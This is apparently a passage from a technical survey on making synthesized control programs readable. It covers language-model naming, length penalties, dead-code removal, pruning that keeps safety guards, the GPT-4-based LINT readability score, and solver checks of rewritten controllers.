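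### When a language model writes the names

Gentili, Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *Predicate Renaming via Large Language Models*, asked language models to replace placeholders like `p1` in logical rules, because renaming by hand takes a domain expert, who is often unavailable. They tested the models on hand-crafted rules and concluded that they show potential for this. However, hand-crafted rules usually express a recognizable idea, while a program fragment found by search may not. Gentili and colleagues also note that the same prompt can produce different output each time. Two versions of a controller might therefore use different names for the same function, which would make them harder to compare.

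Two functions in LILO's drawing library draw polygons, but their names describe looping, moving and rotating, so a reader has to work out that the result is a polygon. The language model also writes the function descriptions one after another and can carry a statement over from one to the next. In one case, it described a length as doubling when it stays constant. Later names can build on earlier ones, so a single mistake may spread.

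More serious naming mistakes are easy to make in control programs. One test in the ball-in-cup program described earlier checks whether an absolute distance is greater than −12.071, which is always true. A language model might reasonably name the result `ball_is_far_away`, and a reader would think the program responds to the ball's distance. In the fertilizer program, the model might call nitrogen minus days `nitrogen_surplus`. The bare formula looks strange enough to make an agronomist suspicious, but the name would hide the problem.

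Both names describe a sensible purpose that the code doesn't serve. Language models learn from code that people wrote for a purpose, so they may tend to invent one for code that a search produced without any. Unlike a complete rewrite by a language model, renaming can't change what the program does, so tests of its behaviour won't reveal a bad name.

Names that describe facts are easier to check than names that describe purposes. To check `ball_above_paddle`, a designer can write an independent definition and compare it with the program's value in thousands of recorded states. The same comparison would immediately show that `ball_is_far_away` is a misleading name, because its value never changes. To check `prevent_overshoot`, the designer has to disable that part of the program and see whether the program overshoots more often. Until someone has done this, `speed_term` is a safer name for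 it.

### Why a length penalty works against names

A search that penalizes size will tend to remove helpful names. Storing a fragment of k symbols that occurs n times saves n(k − 1) − k symbols, so storing a fragment that occurs only once always adds one symbol, however long the fragment is. Not counting its action, the braking rule has nine symbols as a single expression and eleven when `stopping_distance` and `spare_distance` are separate, because each is used only once. Both versions earn the same return, so a search with any length penalty will prefer the single expression.

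Inductive logic programming has a formal version of this preference. *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures*, *Predicate Invention by Learning From Failures* (2021), counts an invented term as "useful" only if it reduces the total number of literals, meaning the conditions and conclusions in the rules. Applied to the four relations that Muggleton and colleagues gave their students, this definition produces the following results:

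| Relation | Literals without `p1` | Literals with `p1` | Does `p1` count as useful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 6 | 7 | No |
| Grandparent | 12 | 7 | Yes |
| Great-grandparent | 32 | 8 | Yes |
| Ancestor | 10 | 9 | Yes |

"Parent" is the same everyday concept in all four cases, and it fails the test for "grandfather" only because the rules use it just once. Some systems are stricter. *Best-Effort Inductive Logic Programming via Fine-grained Cost-based Hypothesis Generation* (2017) describes one that penalizes every invented term and adds a further penalty when a rule uses the same term more than once, as the "grandparent" rule does with `p1`.

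Favouring short programs during a search helps the learning algorithm. According to *Inductive logic programming at 30* (2020), most systems struggle to learn large programs, and invented terms can help by making the programs smaller. *Turning 30* (2020) adds that smaller programs can be learned from fewer examples and tend to predict more accurately. However, a value that appears only once may still be the one a reader most needs explained.

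A designer can easily avoid this conflict for intermediate variables by letting the search find a compact program and adding names afterwards, since splitting expressions and naming their parts doesn't change behaviour. Any size limit should then apply to the program before the names are added, or the designer will have to delete them to meet it. Reusable functions are different because the search uses them while it runs. For those, the designer can count the size of each definition once across all the tasks, as LILO does, so that a function used once in each of ten controllers still reduces the total size.

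## Simplifying a program after synthesis

A search keeps whatever code gets a high return, even if some of its tests are always true and some of its branches never run. Good names don't remove this unneeded code, so a designer may want to shorten the finished program before naming its parts. Exact simplifications leave every action, and therefore the return, unchanged, while lossy ones may change some actions to make the program smaller. Many simplifications are exact only in the states that a particular task can produce, and these need the most care.

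### Exact steps on a six-line tree

This invented rule for a car contains several kinds of clutter:

```python
if speed > 6 / 2:
    action = "brake" if speed > 1 else "coast"
elif gap - speed < 10 - speed:
    action = "brake"
else:
    action = "brake" if gap < 4 else "accelerate"
```

The following steps shorten it without changing what the car does:

1. Fold constants. A calculation on fixed numbers always has the same result, so `6 / 2` becomes `3`.
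2. Apply algebraic identities. Adding `speed` to both sides turns `gap - speed < 10 - speed` into `gap < 10`.
3. Remove impossible branches. When the second line runs, the speed is already above 3, so it is also above 1 and the car never coasts. The last line runs only when the gap is at least 10, so `gap < 4` is never true there.
4. Merge branches with the same action. The car now brakes when the speed is above 3 and also when the gap is below 10, so a single condition can cover both cases.

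```python
if speed > 3 or gap < 10:
    action = "brake"
else:
    action = "accelerate"
```

The program now has two tests instead of four, and a reader no longer wonders when the car coasts. One step can make another easier. For example, the impossible condition `gap < 4` is easy to spot only after the algebra has produced `gap < 10`.

All of this simplification can be automated. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (2024) removes impossible branches from decision trees with two rules. One deletes a test whose threshold lies outside the variable's range, such as `x <= -0.1` when `x` is always between 0 and 1. The other deletes a test that an earlier one has already settled, such as `x <= 0.6` when `x <= 0.5` is already known to be true.

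Merging two branches with the same action is also simple when they come from the same test, and INTERPRETER does some of this when it prints a tree. Merging is harder when the branches are in different parts of the tree. To get an equivalent tree with fewer nodes, *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) treats each leaf as a box in the state space, sorts the thresholds for each variable, and expands boxes across regions that have the same actions.

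Some exact steps make a program shorter but harder to read. Replacing `stopping_distance` with its formula, for example, removes a line but also a useful name. Algebraic identities assume exact arithmetic, but a computer rounds the result of each operation, so a test rewritten using an identity may behave differently extremely close to its threshold.

### Useless code that syntax cannot reveal

Some code is useless only because of the task. Bashir, Bowling and Lelis, in *Revisiting the Assessment of Programmatic Policy Interpretability*, a later version of their paper on the LINT score, deliberately added useless code to synthesized programs. One of their snippets for the strategy game MicroRTS is:

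```
if u.canHarvest():
    for unit u:
        if u.isBuilder():
            pass
        else:
            u.harvest(50)
```

The snippet orders every unit that isn't a builder to harvest resources. In MicroRTS, only builders can harvest, so the order has no effect. In a game with other harvesters, the same lines could change the outcome. A tool that analyzes only the syntax therefore can't determine whether deleting the lines is safe.

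The paper's other snippets require different kinds of knowledge:

| Useless code | Why it has no effect | What a simplifier has to know |
|---|---|---|
| A `while leftIsClear` loop at the start of the `else` branch of `if leftIsClear` | The condition is always false at that point | Logic |
| `if markersPresent then pickMarker`, after a left turn inside `while noMarkersPresent` | Turning doesn't put a marker on the floor | What each command does |
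| The `harvest` order above | Only builders can harvest | The rules of the game |

A search can produce the same kind of clutter without any help. The paper includes this synthesized program for TopOff, a Karel task in which the robot starts in the bottom-left corner of an empty grid and has to add a marker to every marker on the bottom row:

```
move
repeat 10 times
    if markersPresent
        while rightIsClear
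            move
            move
        putMarker
        while not leftIsClear
            turnLeft
            move
            turnLeft
            move
            turnRight
    move
```

If the robot starts facing along the row, it always has a wall on its right and open floor on its left. Neither of the inner loops ever runs, so the program does the same as this one:

```
move
repeat 10 times
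    if markersPresent
        putMarker
    move
```

The shorter program makes both the strategy and a weakness obvious. The robot moves before its first check, so it would miss a marker in the starting cell. But the shorter program is equivalent to the original only along the bottom wall. If the robot started a few rows higher, the loop that tests `rightIsClear` would run and the two programs would behave differently.

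Bashir and colleagues showed the 14-line version of TopOff to 33 people with programming experience and asked which of several videos matched it. Only 31% chose correctly, compared with 75% for a five-line program that climbs stairs. The dead loops may partly explain the difference, but the two programs also do different things, and nobody tested the short version of TopOff.

### A dead branch in a steel-rolling controller

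Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues (2026), in *From Language Models to Control Policies*, used a language model to write Python controllers for a simulated steel mill. A hot slab passes between rollers several times until it reaches a target thickness. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll. The best controller from 52 searches contains logic like this, with shorter names and some details left out:

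```python
remaining = thickness - target
if 0 < remaining <= max_reduction:
    return finishing_pass
if remaining < max_reduction:
    # conservative: split into two passes
    reduction = remaining * 0.5
else:
    reduction = thickness * (1 - exp(-strain))
```

Siboni and colleagues point out that the conservative branch is dead code, because the first `if` already selects a single pass whenever one can finish the job. The comment makes this worse, because a reader who trusts it will expect the controller to finish a slab in two gentle passes.

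Deleting the branch may still be a mistake. According to the listing, it can run if `remaining` is zero or negative, which means the slab is already at or below its target thickness. This doesn't happen in the simulation, because the episode ends at the target, but a faulty gauge or a late stop signal might cause it in a real mill. The branch would then request a reduction of zero or less, which the surrounding software limits to zero. Without the branch, the last line would order the mill to thin the slab further.

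The branch happens to work as a safety guard, although its comment describes something else. A better simplification is to change its test to `if remaining <= 0` and set the reduction to zero. As long as the mill can make some reduction, this gives the same action after the software applies its limits. It also lets the reader see what the branch is for.

### Pruning branches that rarely run

Lossy methods often start by looking for parts of a program that hardly matter. Ringer and Tokio run a decision tree on its task, count how often each node is visited and remove the least visited ones. They keep the smaller tree only if its average reward stays above a set minimum. Otherwise they restore the nodes, try removing others and retry the failed removals later. They stop when every remaining removal would push the reward below the minimum.

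*Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) applies a similar procedure to state machines extracted from neural networks that play Atari games. It tests branches one at a time, from the least visited to the most visited, and deletes each one that isn't needed to maintain performance. Many of the choices turned out to make little difference to performance. One machine lost its only decision point, leaving a fixed sequence of actions that doesn't depend on what's on the screen. That sequence is easy to read, but it would probably fail if anything in the game started to vary.

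A branch that never runs in testing may also be there for emergencies. Suppose a robot's program contains `if motor_temperature > 90: stop`, and the motor doesn't overheat in 1,000 test episodes. If overheating occurs in a fraction p of episodes, the chance of missing it in n episodes is

(1 − p)ⁿ

A fault that occurs once in 1,000 episodes has a 37% chance of not appearing in the test. A fault would have to occur about once in 334 episodes to have a 95% chance of appearing.

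Longer testing doesn't fully prevent pruning from removing guards against rare faults, because a minimum average return gives rare events little weight. If overheating occurs once in 10,000 episodes and lowers the return by 500 points when unguarded, deleting the guard lowers the average return by only 0.05 points. A designer who allows a loss of one point would accept the deletion even with perfect measurements. It is safer to mark such guards in advance so that the pruning method keeps them, and to test the program with deliberately created faults.

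Pruning can also send a program into situations that the visit counts don't cover. *Ranking Policy Decisions* (2020) ranks states by how much a policy's decision matters there, then replaces the less important decisions with a simple default action. In one case, 75% of the states the pruned policy visited had not come up during the ranking. The policy used the default action in all of them, so it mostly stopped following the original. The paper suggests keeping the original policy's action in any state the ranking didn't cover. For a program, that would mean keeping branches that have never run and pruning only those that proved unimportant when they ran.

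*dtControl2+ε* (2026) avoids sampling by using a model checker, software that calculates a controller's value from a complete description of the system. For every test that leads directly to two leaves, the method tries replacing all three nodes with a single leaf. It checks each resulting tree, keeps the one that loses the least value, and repeats the process as long as the total loss stays within a limit, ε. The calculation includes rare events with their correct probabilities if the description includes them. But if the value is an average, the method can still remove a rarely needed guard.

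A designer can also fit a new, smaller program to imitate the long one, which is distillation with the long program as the teacher. Refitting can find a better structure than pruning, since pruning can only remove existing tests. But it can also copy behavior the smaller program doesn't need. On the Frozen Lake map, for example, VIPER used its few leaves on areas that an agent following its tree never reached.

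### Pruning without losing a safety guarantee

Some synthesis tools produce a permissive controller, which lists every safe action in each state instead of choosing one. *SOS* (Ashok, Kretinsky and colleagues, 2019) presents a way to prune such controllers that is guaranteed to keep them safe. Its main example is a cruise control system that must never get too close to the car in front but should otherwise follow it closely.

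Safe pruning looks for a test in a decision tree with a leaf on each side. Suppose one leaf permits only slowing down, while the other permits slowing down or keeping the same speed. Safe pruning replaces the test and its leaves with one leaf that permits only slowing down. If the leaves have no action in common, the test stays. An ordinary pruning method might instead choose the action that is safe in most of the states, which could cause a crash in the others.

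After pruning, a learning algorithm finds the best-performing choice among the actions that are still permitted, and another algorithm writes the result as an exact decision tree. In the next table, the cost is the total distance to the car in front, so lower is better:

| Version | Nodes in the tree | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| No pruning | 2,713 | 2,627 |
| One round of pruning | 1,725 | 3,618 |
| Two rounds | 1,267 | 4,240 |
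| Two rounds, without splitting groups of fewer than 20 states | 1,131 | 14,039 |

The original controller was a list of 5.9 million entries, of which about 305,000 involved a real decision. Turning the list into a tree of 2,713 nodes lost nothing. Two rounds of pruning then removed over half of the nodes but raised the cost by 61%. Removing another 136 nodes more than tripled the cost. Every version is safe, so a designer who checked only the safety guarantee would not notice the increase in cost.

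Pruning can occasionally improve a controller's performance as well as shrink it. For a system that heats two rooms, a mild restriction reduced the tree from 543 nodes to 497 and lowered the controller's cost from 2,096 to 1,989. Ashok and colleagues suspect that the learning algorithm found a good controller more easily because it had fewer actions to choose from.

Safe pruning needs a controller that permits more than one action. Most programs in this field choose a single action in each state, which leaves no alternatives to remove. Safe pruning also guarantees only that the controller never enters a forbidden state. For example, a robot that has to reach a door may be allowed either to wait or to move. If pruning keeps only "wait", the robot stays safe but never reaches the door. To avoid this, *dtControl 2.0* (Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues, 2021) suggests permitting only actions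 that make progress towards the goal.

Their tool, dtControl, turns large controllers into decision trees and can drop permitted actions while it builds the tree. The results for cruise control show how misleading size can be:

| Form of the controller | Size | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Table of states and permitted actions | 300,000 lines (418 MB) | Can follow closely |
| Exact tree with ordinary tests | 987 nodes | Same as the table |
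| Tree that drops permitted actions | 3 nodes | Safe, but slows to the minimum speed |
| Exact tree with tests based on physics | 11 nodes | Same as the table |

The three-node tree is easy to read but unsuitable as a cruise controller. The 11-node tree keeps every permitted action, and it is much smaller than the 987-node tree because its tests come from the equations of motion. An engineer can give dtControl a template, such as the distance plus an unknown constant times the difference in speed, and the software looks for suitable constants. This form of refitting changes the expressions used in the tests without changing the controller's behaviour.

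Ashok and colleagues report that the 11-node tree was clear enough for them to find a bug in the original model of the cars. This is encouraging, but it is an anecdote from the tool's builders. Other controllers stay unreadable after compression. For a truck with a trailer, the tool reduced 1.4 million states to 31,499 nodes, even though it was free to drop permitted actions. The tool's first version did better on simpler systems, and Ashok, Jackermeier and colleagues (2020) report in *dtControl* that they obtained trees with fewer than ten tests on 5 of 10 case studies.

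### What happens when useless lines are added

The most direct test of dead code comes from experiments that added it. Bashir and colleagues measured the effect with their LINT score, which they compute in these steps:

1. GPT-4 receives a program and a description of its language, and explains in ordinary words what the program does. Its instructions forbid programming jargon and line-by-line descriptions.
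2. Another copy of GPT-4 checks the explanation for jargon. If it finds any, the first copy writes a new explanation.
3. A further copy receives the explanation and the description of the language, but not the program, and tries to rebuild the program.
4. Ordinary software compares the behaviour of the original and the rebuilt program, for example by counting how often they choose the same action.

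This method treats a program as readable if it can be rebuilt from a description of its behaviour. The software tries to rebuild the program five times from each description and keeps the best score.

The researchers applied this to 20 synthesized MicroRTS policies, then added useless lines to the same policies and repeated the test. They compared behaviour in matches against ten opponents:

| Measure | Original | 10 useless lines added | 23 useless lines added |
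|---|---|---|---|
| Same action | 0.945 | 0.866 | 0.732 |
| Same match result | 0.840 | 0.705 | 0.490 |

These policies are fairly similar. A different policy picked at random from the same 20 agreed with the original on 73.3% of actions. With 23 useless lines, the rebuilt programs matched the originals no better than a randomly chosen policy did.

This supports removing dead code only indirectly. The reader was GPT-4, which may have trouble with different things than a person would. Adding useless lines also made the programs longer, and 23 lines of working code might have lowered the score too. Finally, the researchers wrote the useless lines themselves and did not test removing any, and deleting the useless code that a search leaves behind may help more or less than avoiding theirs.

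The later version of the paper adds human readers. Sixty people with varied programming experience read two of the MicroRTS policies, both with and without useless lines. They rated how interpretable each program was from 1 to 5, then chose the video that matched it:

| Program | Average rating | Correct video |
|---|---|---|
| Policy 1 | 3.90 | 56% |
| Policy 1 with useless lines | 3.40 | 49% |
| Policy 2 | 3.90 | 59% |
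| Policy 2 with useless lines | 3.19 | 40% |

The useless lines lowered the ratings by a statistically significant amount. People also chose the correct video less often, but those differences were not significant. This is direct evidence that clutter makes synthesized programs seem harder to read, and weaker evidence that it makes them harder to understand. However, the useless lines made the programs longer, so the effects of uselessness and length can't be separated. It is unclear how much clutter people saw, because the paper's text gives 35 added lines for the heavier treatment, but its table shows both programs growing from 11 lines to 23.

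GPT-4's scores also fell in the later version, from 0.721 to 0.646 with light clutter and to 0.578 with heavy clutter. Scores are lower overall partly because the new method averages repeated attempts instead of keeping the best one.

### Rewriting by a language model

A language model can make changes that are hard to express as fixed rules. It can replace an awkward loop, move related lines together and choose names in one rewrite. If its instructions describe the grid, it might also detect that the inner loops in the TopOff program never run. But the new program isn't guaranteed to behave like the old one.

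In the LINT experiments, a model rebuilt programs from descriptions alone, and the results give some idea of how often rewriting a program changes its behaviour. In the first version, even the best of five attempts changed the match result in 16% of games. In the later version, average agreement on actions for the Karel programs was 93% for climbing stairs, 63% for finding a marker in a maze, and below 5% for the other three tasks. These rewrites were unusually difficult because the model couldn't see the original code. A model that could see it would probably preserve more of the program's behaviour.

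One successful attempt shows what a model can restructure. The original maze program is on the left and the rebuilt one is on the right:

```
while noMarkersPresent           while not markersPresent
    if rightIsClear                  if rightIsClear
        turnRight                        turnRight
    else                                 move
        while not frontIsClear       else
            turnLeft                     if frontIsClear
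    move                                     move

else

turnLeft
```

The original program keeps turning left until the way ahead is clear, while the rebuilt one checks the right-hand side again after every left turn. The two are equivalent because, after a left turn on the grid, the robot's right side faces the wall that was just in front of it, so the extra check always fails. The rebuilt program is two lines longer, but some readers may find it easier to follow without the inner loop.

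Another rebuilt program shows that identical behavior in tests doesn't prove two programs equivalent. The original MicroRTS policy trains Workers in an inner loop, which gives this task priority over everything else. GPT-4 moved the command to the outer loop, where other commands could use up the resources first. The two programs behaved identically in the test matches because the player starts without a Barracks and doesn't yet have the resources to build one, so no other command can use them first. In a match that started with a Barracks, the programs could behave differently.

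To show that a rewrite is exact, software has to establish that there is no state s in which

old(s) ≠ new(s)

For many programs without loops, a constraint solver can check whether the simplified version ever behaves differently from the original. It either proves that no state makes them differ or returns an example of one that does. Facts about the task are added as conditions, such as "only builders can harvest" or "the slab is thicker than its target". The proof then holds only where those conditions hold, so the program's documentation should include them. If a program has memory, the check also has to confirm that both versions store equivalent information after every step.

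Siboni and colleagues used the Z3 solver to prove that none of their 174 steel-rolling controllers orders a reduction past the target thickness. For some other properties, they compared two copies of one controller that receive different inputs. They didn't compare a controller with a rewritten version, but the same technique could do this by giving both versions the same input.

The researchers also found that such checks can go wrong. An error in the software that translated Python for the solver led it to "prove" for 63 controllers that a thicker slab never gets a smaller reduction. The software had kept an outdated value for code it couldn't translate, so the solver was checking a reduction that never changed. After the researchers fixed the error, the solver could no longer prove this for any controller. Testing on 207 inputs wasn't enough either, because it missed a violation in the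 best controller. A simple precaution is to change one threshold on purpose and see whether the checker detects the change.

Very small differences can matter too. In one run, the best steel controller had 3.400015 millimetres left to remove, but the mill could take off at most 3.4 in a pass, so the finishing branch didn't run. The controller instead output a reduction of about half a millimetre, which the simulator ignores because it is less than one millimetre, and this repeated on every pass until the episode ended. A rewrite that rounds its sums slightly differently could cause or prevent a stall like this. When a solver finds a state in which two versions disagree, a person should run the program from that state before deciding that the difference is harmless.
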